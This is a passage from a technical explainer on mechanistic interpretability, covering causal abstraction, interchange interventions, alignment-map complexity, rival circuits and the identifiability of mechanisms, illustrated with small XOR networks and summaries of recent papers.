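3. An alignment map τ, which translates each state of L into a state of H. Here, OR is true when h1 is at least 1, AND is true when h2 is 1, and we read the answer from y.
4. A set of paired interventions. For each intervention i on L, ω(i) is its counterpart on H. Setting h2 to 0 corresponds to setting AND to false, and setting h1 to either 1 or 2 corresponds to setting OR to true.
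5. The requirement that, for every pair of interventions,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Run gives the values that all the variables take after the intervention. On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the simpler model. Both must produce the same state.

If the input is (1, 1) and we set h2 to 0, the network has h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and y = 2. In the simpler model's terms, OR is true, AND is false and, if we count 2 as true, the answer is true. If we instead set AND to false directly in the simpler model, OR is still true because the inputs are still 1, so the answer is also true.

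The alignment map determines which interventions on the network and on the simpler model H are paired, so we can't choose the pairing separately. An intervention on the network limits it to certain states, and the matching intervention on H limits H to exactly the states that the map translates those into. Every state of H, and every intervention on H that we want to consider, must have at least one counterpart in the network. Otherwise H could contain variables that correspond to nothing in the network.

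In a constructive abstraction, each variable of H has its own set of variables in L, and these sets don't overlap. Geiger and colleagues show that we can build any such abstraction with three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. The XOR example only merges values, since h1 = 1 and h1 = 2 both count as OR being true.

Simplifying a small network by Geiger, Harding and Icard takes all three operations. As in their main example, the network compares x1 with x2 and x3 with x4. Each input is 0 or 1. Two of the hidden units are ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). Both are 0 when x1 and x2 are equal, and exactly one is 1 when they differ. The simpler model merges these units into one variable, "x1 equals x2", and merges the corresponding units for x3 and x4 in the same way. It drops the whole next layer, and its final answer is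 true when the network's output y is 0 or less.

### How we read the output

In the XOR network, y depends only on h1 and h2, so six combinations of their values cover every intervention on the hidden units for any input.

| h1 | h2 | OR | AND | Answer of the simpler model | y | Does y equal the answer (true = 1, false = 0)? | Is the answer right if y > 0.5 means true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
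| 0 | 0 | False | False | False | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | True | False | True | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | True | False | True | 2 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | False | True | False | −2 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | True | True | False | −1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | True | True | False | 0 | Yes | Yes |

If we compare y directly with the answer, the simpler model is right in three of the six cases, the ones that occur without intervention. If we read y as true when it exceeds 0.5, the simpler model is right in all six. So whether "OR and not AND" is an abstraction of this network depends on how we read the output.

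Changing the formula for the answer would not make the causal model match the network's raw output. When h2 is 0, the network gives y = 1 for h1 = 1 and y = 2 for h1 = 2, but OR is true and AND is false in both cases, so no function of OR and AND can predict both outputs. In Jurafsky and Martin's version, where a final ReLU turns negative outputs into 0, the raw output matches in five cases and fails only for h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.

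The right reading depends on what we want to explain. If we use the network to classify inputs, the difference between 1 and 2 doesn't matter. If another calculation uses y, it may matter a lot. For language models, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reads the output as the most probable answer. Under this reading, an intervention that makes the model less confident without changing its answer counts as having no effect, even though it would show up in the logit differences that researchers measure in patching experiments.

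### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers test a sample of interchange interventions. In each test, they take a variable's value from the simpler model's run on a source input and copy it into that model's run on a base input. They then do the same in the network, copying the activations that encode the variable. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of tests in which the network and the simpler model produce the same output.

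In the XOR network, there are 16 ways to pair a base with a source. If we copy h2 from the source to the base in the network, and do the same with AND in the simpler model, the raw outputs match for 10 of the 16 pairs, an accuracy of 62.5%. With the cut-off at 0.5, the accuracy is 100%. The raw accuracy is above 50%, even though only three of the six combinations match, because those three come up more often among the 16 pairs.

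Geiger and colleagues use this accuracy to measure how close a model comes to being an abstraction. But this test is easier to satisfy than the definition, because it compares only the answers, while the equation also covers the variables in between, and because it uses only values that some input produces. Guessing would already give 50% accuracy on a question with two equally common answers.

### When an abstraction has cycles

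An abstraction of an acyclic model can contain cycles. Suppose a network computes p1, uses it to compute q, and uses q to compute p2. If we merge p1 and p2 into one variable P, then q depends on P and P depends on q.

Geiger and colleagues use bubble sort as an example, an algorithm that goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. A model of the algorithm with separate variables for every step is acyclic. They abstract it into a cyclic model whose equations are true of any sorted list.

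We can see how this happens with a list of two numbers, a and b. Each pass puts the smaller number in a and the larger in b. If we ignore the separate passes and describe only the state in which nothing changes any more, the equations are

a = min(a, b)

b = max(a, b)

Now a depends on b, and b depends on a. Any pair in which a is no larger than b satisfies both equations, whereas an acyclic model has only one solution for each input. We can therefore infer from the cyclic model that the list ends up sorted, but not which numbers it contains. The model still predicts some effects of interventions. If we hold a at 5, the remaining equation implies that b is at least 5, and running the algorithm under the same intervention gives the same result.

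A correct diagram of the algorithm in a feedforward network therefore doesn't have to be a DAG, even though the network's own graph is one. But most work on matching networks to algorithms covers only acyclic algorithms, and the rest of this section does too.

### Searching for variables in rotated spaces

In a constructive abstraction, separate neurons encode separate variables, which trained networks often don't do. Suppose that a layer contains these two numbers instead of h1 and h2, and that the output copies p:

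p = h1 − 2·h2

q = 2·h1 + h2

Overwriting q never changes the output, so q can't encode OR or AND, both of which affect the answer in the simpler model. That leaves only p, and one neuron can't encode the two variables separately.

We can solve this problem by changing coordinates to h1 = (p + 2q)/5 and h2 = (q − 2p)/5. On the input (1, 1), p is 0 and q is 5. To set AND to false, we convert these to h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, change h2 to 0, and convert back to p = 2 and q = 4. The output is now 2, which we read as true. In the h1 and h2 coordinates, all six combinations match again. Switching between the two pairs of coordinates is a rotation plus a change of scale.

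Distributed alignment search, which researchers usually shorten to DAS, finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm and a layer, decides how many coordinates each variable will get, and starts with an arbitrary rotation. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate the layer's activations in both runs.
2. Replace the coordinates for one variable in the base run with those from the source run.
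3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Run the algorithm with the same replacement, and adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more probable in the network.

The network's weights stay the same throughout. At the end, the researcher measures the interchange-intervention accuracy on examples that the search did not use.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a trained network that compares the relations in two pairs of objects. A search for sets of neurons that encode the two comparisons failed, but a rotation within a layer was enough to match the network to the algorithm.

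### Why almost any network can match almost any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction allows the change of coordinates to be any function that gives each state of a layer different coordinates, not just a rotation, so that we can always convert back to the layer's activations. Sutter and colleagues call this change of coordinates the alignment map, though here the term also covers how one reads the variables from the new coordinates.

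They prove that if we allow every such function, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions. The theorem applies only to interventions that use values obtained from actual inputs, which are the interventions researchers normally test.

- **Countable inputs.** It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts, and of digital images of a fixed size.
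- **No lost information.** Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet this condition with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.
- **Reachable answers.** In every layer, there must be activations that lead the network to each possible answer, without a tie. This can fail when a language model has too few dimensions for its vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.
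- **Enough room.** The network must have enough neurons and layers to give each variable its own neuron in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- **Correct outputs.** The network must solve the task that the algorithm solves.

We can illustrate the proof with a larger network that computes XOR and has a hidden layer whose activations differ for each of the four possible input pairs. We want to match this network to an algorithm that first computes P, which is true when only x1 is 1. The algorithm then answers "true" if P is true or if only x2 is 1.

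We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. We choose two new coordinates, c and d, that both equal k on input k. The coordinate c encodes P, which is true when c = 3 and false otherwise. We leave d free.

Suppose we copy P from input 3 into a run on input 1. The coordinates become c = 3 and d = 1. No input produces this combination, so we can convert it back into any activations we like. P is now true, so the algorithm outputs "true", and we choose activations that make the network output "true" as well. If we match the algorithm's output in this way for all 12 mixed combinations, using different activations for each, the network's output matches the algorithm's after every intervention on P.

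The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. A coordinate can take uncountably many values, so there are always enough numbers to label the inputs. Each answer also has enough activations. If some activations lead to an answer without a tie, all activations close enough to them lead to the same answer, because the network's output changes continuously. The spare coordinates preserve the information that later layers need.

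In this construction, the map carries out the whole algorithm. It contains the value of P for each input and the correct answer for each intervention, so the network only has to turn suitable activations into answers. The original XOR network doesn't meet the assumptions. Its hidden layer has no spare neuron and gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activations, so no map from those activations could recover P.

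Geiger, Harding and Icard interpret the proof as a method for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm. But such control is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses when nobody intervenes.

### What happened in experiments

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. They started with the task of comparing two pairs, using pairs of vectors. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons each and was more than 99% accurate. They tested one algorithm that makes both comparisons before combining the results, and another that makes only the left comparison as a separate step.

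| Change of coordinates | What it assumes | Result for these algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each variable has its own neurons | Generally the lowest accuracy |
| Linear, by rotation or reflection | Each variable has its own directions | Accuracy fell substantially in the third layer |
| Non-linear, by a reversible neural network | A variable may have any reversible encoding | Close to perfect in every layer |

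The comparisons seem easier to find in the early layers when the maps are linear, but this difference between layers disappears when the maps are non-linear. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

None of the three kinds of map matched the network to one algorithm, which copies the first vector unchanged and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed at around 50%, even though the theorem suggests that a match should exist. The non-linear map couldn't fit this algorithm on 1.28 million training examples, but exceeded 99% accuracy when it had to fit only 1,000. Sutter and colleagues also found no two inputs with the same activations in samples of 1.28 million. The non-linear map probably failed because it was too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

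Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the names task. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They intervened on half of the dimensions in each model's middle layer.

Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. They also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, although neither model can do the task. A repeat of the experiment used five versions of the 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds. The search found a perfect match for most of these versions but failed to find one for a single seed.

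The theorem assumes correct outputs, so it doesn't cover models that fail the task. A failing model can still score 100% because the test compares answers after an intervention, and by then the map has changed the activations that the rest of the model receives. The names task also has just two possible answers, so the map only has to choose between outcomes the model can already produce.

### Subspaces that mislead

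Using only linear maps, as these results might suggest, can also mislead. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion". According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of the finding, changing a subspace can alter a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the intended feature.

A network with one input x, either 0 or 1, shows how this can happen. It has three hidden units:

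u = x, v = 0, w = x

y = w + 2v

In normal runs, only w carries x to the output y. The unit u also contains x, but y doesn't depend on u. The unit v could affect y, but it is always 0.

We can now treat the direction in which u and v increase equally as a variable. Copying its value from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 raises both u and v by 0.5. Only the change in v affects y, raising it from 0 to 1. Copying in the opposite direction lowers y from 1 to 0. An algorithm that stores x in this direction and outputs it therefore has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, even though the copying never changes w and v plays no part in any normal run.

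Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply the same year. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than from a fundamental flaw in the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The example above gives this argument some support, because the chosen direction does control y. But someone who wants to know how the network normally gets from x to y would still draw the wrong conclusion. Checking the individual units would reveal the problem, because the intervention sets v to 0.5 or −0.5, values that no input produces.

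### Which maps to allow

The best evidence for restricting maps to linear ones comes from networks whose algorithm Sutter and colleagues chose themselves. The task was to decide whether

(A and B) or (B and C)

where A, B and C each say whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm works out "A and B" and "B and C" separately. Another works out B and "A or C", then checks that both are true. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the variables of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another network to encode those of the second algorithm.

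With linear maps, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly in that layer, but matched the other algorithm with an accuracy of only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, which are more powerful, these differences almost vanished, so only the linear maps could identify the correct algorithm. However, the training had placed the variables in separate neurons, which is the easiest case for a simple map.

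Networks that learn without such guidance may encode information differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction gives the symbol and the vector's order of magnitude gives the position in the sequence, so several positions share a line and no linear map can separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. But most search methods assume linear encoding, so they would not find one.

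A linear map can also add information that the network doesn't use. The network with p and q matches "OR and not AND" perfectly after a rotation, even though p already contains the answer and nothing later in the network uses OR or AND. On the names task, linear maps sometimes had higher accuracy than the model itself, so Sutter and colleagues suggest that these maps may partly learn the task too.

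Another approach is to prefer simpler maps without insisting that they be linear. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers did so only after the model had started to learn the task, and the linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. We can therefore learn something about the model from how complex the map needs to be that we can't learn from the accuracy of the most powerful map.

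It is hard to decide when an alignment map is too complex. Researchers have debated the same question about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, because a powerful probe may learn to calculate the variable rather than read it. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, and measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say these efforts never settled the question for probes, and they know of no principled way to settle it for alignment maps.

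Testing a map on new inputs addresses the weakness in the proof more directly, since the map in the proof relies on a separate entry for each input. However, a standard test set may be too similar to the inputs used to find the map to expose this problem. The untrained Pythia models reached 100% on sentences the search had not used, but those sentences contained names it had used.

When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even a complex map could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still reached 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well. Training must therefore have given the model a way to encode the order of the names that works for names in general, and a non-linear map can find it without just memorising the examples.

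This test is the most promising of the three, and it doesn't rule out non-linear encodings in advance. But so far the comparison covers only one layer of one model on one task, and a map that works on new names may not work on new kinds of sentence. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that the right restrictions may differ between tasks and between kinds of system. More than one map may pass the test, because several algorithms can match the same network under equally strict conditions.

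## When several mechanisms fit the same network

We can also say that the XOR network counts the inputs that are 1 and outputs true if the count is 1. This causal model has one intermediate variable, the count, whereas the model with OR and AND has two.

To match the counting model to the network, we treat the whole hidden layer, H = (h1, h2), as one variable. On the four inputs, H takes only three values.

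| H | Count | Answer | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | False | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | True | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | False | 0 |

If we copy H from a source run into a base run, the network gives the source's output. Copying the count does the same in the counting model. The network and the model therefore agree for all 16 pairs of base and source, even if we compare y directly with the answer. The model with OR and AND also passes this test, provided we always copy both variables together.

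Overwriting h2 alone separates the two models. In the model with OR and AND, setting h2 to 0 means setting AND to false. The counting model has no matching intervention. On the input (1, 1), setting h2 to 0 gives H = (2, 0), which doesn't correspond to any count. We could call it a count of 1, since we read y = 2 as true. But then setting h2 to 0 would change a count of 2 to 1 and leave counts of 0 and 1 unchanged, which is different from setting the count to a fixed value.

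So both models fit if we allow only copies of the whole layer, but only the model with OR and AND fits if we also allow changes to single units. Under the first rule, an even simpler model fits. Its one variable records whether the inputs differ, which merges the counts 0 and 2. This model and the one that records the count are the only single-variable models that fit, apart from renaming the variable's values, because a variable that merged a count of 1 with another count could not determine the answer.

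A mechanism is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one candidate or one class of equivalent candidates. The assumptions include which interventions are permitted and which variables are used. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* describes choosing the variables as a subjective step that comes before causal inference. Experiments on the XOR network can't determine whether to treat its hidden layer as one variable or two, but they can reject a model once we have chosen the variables.

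### Rival circuits and rival readings

Researchers usually look for a mechanism in one of two ways, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls bottom-up and top-down. Working bottom-up, they find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. Working top-down, they propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. A bottom-up search may turn up several circuits for one behaviour, or several interpretations of one circuit. A top-down search may turn up several algorithms that match the network, or several places where one algorithm matches. According to the same paper, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that neither approach is identifiable, because the relationship between circuits and algorithms is many-to-many.

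The XOR network is too small to contain rival circuits. If we replace whatever a missing arrow carried with zero, removing any one of the six arrows makes at least one answer wrong. But suppose we add a third hidden unit, h3, with the same formula as h2:

y = h1 − 2·h2 − 2·h3

The answer is still true when y exceeds 0.5, so this network also computes XOR. It has nine arrows and therefore 512 subgraphs, of which 15 compute XOR. Each of the 15 contains all three arrows through h1, and all three arrows through h2, h3 or both. If all three arrows through h2 are present, the subgraph can include any of the eight subsets of the arrows through h3, and vice versa. This gives 8 + 8 − 1 = 15 subgraphs, because the full network is in both groups of eight.

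Only two of the 15 circuits have no unnecessary arrows, and one uses h2 while the other uses h3. Preferring small circuits therefore rules out the other 13 but leaves both of these. Mueller warns about this kind of overdetermination.

Even a single circuit can be interpreted in more than one way. In the original XOR network, we interpreted the output as "OR and not AND". We could equally interpret it as "OR and AND have different values". These interpretations disagree only when OR is false and AND is true, which never happens on a real input, so we can't tell them apart from recorded activations.

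An intervention can show which reading is wrong. If we copy h2 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), we get h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and y = −2. This output counts as false, as "OR and not AND" predicts. But only this one of the 16 pairs of base and source exposes the wrong reading, so that reading still has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 94%. Someone who tested ten of the pairs at random would miss the error more than a third of the time.

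### Transplanting a circuit

The series of posts "Which Circuit is it?" is about choosing among rival circuits in a toy network. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats a candidate circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. It runs the network on a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one, then transplants either the component or the environment from one run into the other, which gives four scores.

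- A circuit is sufficient if transplanting it from the clean run into the corrupted run brings back the clean answer.
- It is necessary if transplanting it from the corrupted run into the clean run destroys the clean answer.
- It is complete if transplanting the clean environment into the corrupted run does not bring back the clean answer.
- It is independent if transplanting the corrupted environment into the clean run leaves the clean answer intact.

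("Complete" has a different meaning here from the one that Wang and colleagues gave it.)

We can compute the scores for the version of the XOR network with the node s = x1 + x2. Let the clean input be (1, 1), with the answer false, and the corrupted input be (0, 1), with the answer true. The candidate circuit is h2 alone, so the environment consists of s and h1. Transplanted nodes keep their stored values, and the network recomputes the others.

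| Score | Input | Values transplanted | y | Answer | Does h2 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | (0, 1) | h2 = 1 | −1 | False | Yes |
| Necessity | (1, 1) | h2 = 0 | 2 | True | Yes |
| Completeness | (0, 1) | s = 2, h1 = 2 | 0 | False | No |
| Independence | (1, 1) | s = 1, h1 = 1 | 1 | True | No |

The unit h2 fails the last two tests because it gets its value from s, which is outside the circuit. When we transplant s, h2 changes with it.

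If we add s to the circuit, the pair passes all four tests. But the circuit is still incomplete because it leaves out h1, without which the network can never output true. We can detect the omission by using different inputs. With (0, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, transplanting h1 alone into the run on (0, 0) raises y from 0 to 1, the clean output.

In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, several circuits also had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity on the toy network's four inputs. Node set 34 had the highest score for both completeness and independence. Choosing among the circuits therefore depended on testing what the rest of the network could do, which researchers often neglect when they test a circuit.

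However, the same set of nodes can have many variants with different arrows, and all the leading variants of number 34 had the same scores. Some of them did not contain one another, so the researchers could not just choose the smallest. A tie is expected if a transplant overwrites whole nodes, because variants with the same nodes then undergo the same experiment. Changing what passes along single arrows might distinguish the variants. The post suggests examining the network's weights instead, since methods that work only on activations may have reached their limit.

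### Two inputs that are always equal

The same inputs matter in all the competing mechanisms discussed so far. But *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a case in which a causal abstraction attributes the output to the wrong input and still passes every test.

The network in the puzzle has two inputs, x1 and x2. It copies x1 to a hidden unit u, then copies u to the output y. x2 leads only to a unit that has no effect on y. We test the network on just two inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so x1 and x2 are always equal.

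The simpler model is a chain, A → B → C, in which each variable copies the one before. Matching B to u and C to y is reasonable, but we also match A to x2, which the network ignores. An abstraction has to predict the state of the network after every permitted intervention, and here we permit interventions only on u.

| Input | Intervention | x2, u and y in the network | A, B and C in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
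| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | Set u and B to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set u and B to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), not among the tests | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows match. Tests that set u to the value it already has also pass, because they change nothing. The chain therefore meets the definition of a valid abstraction of the network, even though it wrongly implies that x2 causes the output, an error that shows up only on the input (1, 0).

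The post concludes that causal abstraction can misdescribe a mechanism and that the definition is probably hard to repair. One reader replied that an abstraction always depends on the inputs considered. For any network and any finite list of inputs, we can build a second network that behaves differently on a new input, though no test on the original inputs could tell the two apart. For instance, we could number the inputs from 1 to n, feed in the number as an extra input, and have the second network ignore it unless it exceeds n.

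The author agreed but thought this missed the point. The complaint was that the abstraction is already wrong about how the network works on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Nobody should expect an abstraction to guarantee what happens on new inputs.

Another reply was to attach a condition to the explanation: "this model applies when x1 = x2". Networks often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they encounter but fail on specially constructed ones, and an explanation of typical behaviour is useful if it includes its limits. The author accepted that the model's predictions are correct under this condition, but denied that correct predictions make it a good explanation, even for inputs that meet the condition.

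The condition removes the false prediction about (1, 0), but a reader of the diagram would still think that x2 matters. Under the condition, nobody can change x2 alone, so there is no evidence that x2 causes y, and the model shouldn't imply that it does. An accurate version would match A to "the shared value of x1 and x2". The post also allows us to treat the two inputs as one node, for a more technical reason.

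One can test a real network by running it on (1, 0), even if that input never occurs naturally. Such a test is harder when the things that always occur together are concepts. For example, if every honest statement in a dataset is also formal, a direction in the activations that seems to encode honesty may encode formality instead. Finding out requires informal honest statements or formal lies.

### Matching claims to evidence

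Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of honesty and formality in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that researchers should specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the alternative explanations the evidence leaves open. They start from Pearl's distinction between observations, interventions and counterfactuals, and apply it to a language model that refuses harmful requests.

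| Evidence | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | One can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Overwriting them changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism for refusal, or the result holds for new kinds of prompt |
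| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model wrongly obeyed, what change would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have produced a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

A claim can go beyond its evidence in two ways. First, it may need a different kind of evidence. For example, training a probe to predict refusal does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. Second, the evidence may be of the right kind but consistent with several answers. A successful circuit search shows that some circuit has a certain effect. Calling that circuit "the mechanism" implies that any other circuit with the same effect is equivalent to it, and repeating the experiment on more prompts does not establish that.

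Whether two explanations count as different therefore depends on the available experiments. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but you can tell them apart with a magnet. Similarly, in the XOR network, you can distinguish the counting model from the model with OR and AND by overwriting h2 alone.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. For example, papers often described the results of patching with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The researchers attribute the problem to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. The figure is rough because it depends on how one interprets such common words, and because language models did most of the classification. When people checked 43 of the claims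 against the original papers, they corrected 16%, mostly for errors about where in the paper a claim appeared.

### Can we verify a counterfactual?

According to Joshi and colleagues, counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable. This is surprising, because we can find out what the XOR network would have done on (1, 1) by rerunning it with h2 = 0.

Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching only performs the intervention, and that the rest of the calculation, inferring the exogenous values and holding them fixed, requires a structural causal model. But the network's own program is such a model, and the recorded input supplies the exogenous values. Geiger and colleagues describe the details of this model as "known, but opaque".

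Patching therefore gives an exact answer to a question about a particular activation on a particular input. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching a transformer gives a true counterfactual, but it seems that it always does if the forward pass is deterministic and the change is fully specified.

Their caution makes more sense for questions about concepts. Suppose we ask what the XOR network would have output on (1, 1) if it had not registered that both inputs were 1. In the model with OR and AND, we set AND to false. The matching change to the network is to set h2 = 0, which gives y = 2, so the output is true. In the counting model, we have to replace the count of 2 with either 1, which gives true, or 0, which gives false. We can calculate each of these results exactly, but we can't determine from the network which of them answers the question.

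A question such as "would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Before running the experiment, researchers must decide which activations encode recognition, what values they would have had, and which other activations to hold fixed. The reliability of the answer depends on all three decisions. The third matters because total and direct effects can differ.

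The same distinction applies to claims that a component is necessary. Joshi and colleagues say that such claims require counterfactual evidence that removing the component would have changed the output on a given input. We can check this with one forward pass. In the network with the extra unit h3, removing h2 on (1, 1) leaves the answer false, so h2 is not necessary for that answer. But the test doesn't show whether h3 was contributing all along or would only have taken over after the removal. We need to know this to describe the mechanism.

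### Do papers state their assumptions?

Economists who claim that a policy had some effect are expected to say which assumptions allow them to infer it. Lin and Liu (2026) argue, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, that interpretability researchers should do the same. For activation patching, the assumptions would include these:

- The chosen components account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
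- Patching does not activate a parallel route that is normally dormant.
- The metric captures the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain.

Lin and Liu distinguish validating a mechanism from identifying it. For example, both of the smallest circuits in the network with h3 compute XOR perfectly, so a faithfulness score based on the answers validates both but can't separate them.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Conmy and colleagues. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers offered a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the claim, and three did so to some extent. The two that kept them separate were criticisms of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so these numbers don't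 measure how common the practice is in the field.

In a larger audit, two people independently assessed 30 papers. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What they classified | Same classification | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The type of causal claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper discloses its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
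| Whether it tests something that could prove the claim wrong | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether it uses a validation score in place of identification | 77% | 0.43 |

Agreement was moderate at best, and low on the question that matters most to the argument. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score instead of identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

Lin and Liu say their most robust finding is that none of the 30 papers had a section devoted to identification assumptions. But the two people saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue, and an abstract would hardly ever reveal whether a paper has such a section. The finding therefore depends mainly on the ten papers whose main text Lin and Liu also searched.

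A paper without such a section may still have considered the problem. Lin and Liu suggest that Wang and colleagues should have tested whether their circuit for the names task accounts for all the routes. Wang and colleagues did test their circuit's completeness, and reported sets of components for which it failed badly. But they did not present completeness as an assumption behind their causal claims, and a reader of the abstract could easily miss it, so the proposal would still have helped.

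Under the proposal, a paper would say whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim and list the assumptions. It would also test at least one assumption, or say what result would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become a formality.

### Treating equivalent mechanisms as one

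We may only need to find a class of answers that are equivalent for our purposes, rather than a single answer. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the right class depends on the task. For classifying texts, it may be enough to know the activations up to any linear change of coordinates, since a linear boundary between two groups remains linear after such a change. Steering a model towards some behaviour may require knowing which subspace encodes a concept, but not which direction within that subspace encodes which part of the concept. Editing a single piece of knowledge may require knowing the individual directions.

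A sparse autoencoder can produce the same reconstruction from different sets of features. If we mix its features in any reversible way and undo the mixing in its second layer, the reconstruction of the activations doesn't change. The penalty that keeps most features at zero excludes many of these mixtures, but it doesn't guarantee a unique set of features. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

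*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* applies the idea to whole algorithms. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the counting model and the model with OR and AND are not equivalent. Suppose a program stores only the count, which has three possible values, and returns true when the count is 1. This program implements the counting model but not the model with OR and AND, because setting those two variables separately requires four combinations of values.

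This principle leads to a method for checking whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either of them works. It has three steps:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing components that do not belong to the circuit for the task.
2. Check whether each network's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other.
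3. Repeat this n times and count the positive results, s. There are two checks in each round, so s is at most 2n.

The score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If the checks are positive half the time, s/n and the congruity are both 1, which means the activations can't be used to tell the other network from a variant.

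The researchers first tried the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score therefore also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

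They then compared language models on the names task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share one circuit, while Pythia models of various sizes share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds more generally, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one in the same family. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers could only guess why.

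The method only partly avoids the problem of rival circuits. Researchers must already have a circuit to know which components to change, and if a network contains two circuits for the same task, the variants may damage the one they overlooked. Two networks that use the same algorithm could also look different if no linear transformation relates the ways they encode its variables.

### Is uniqueness necessary?

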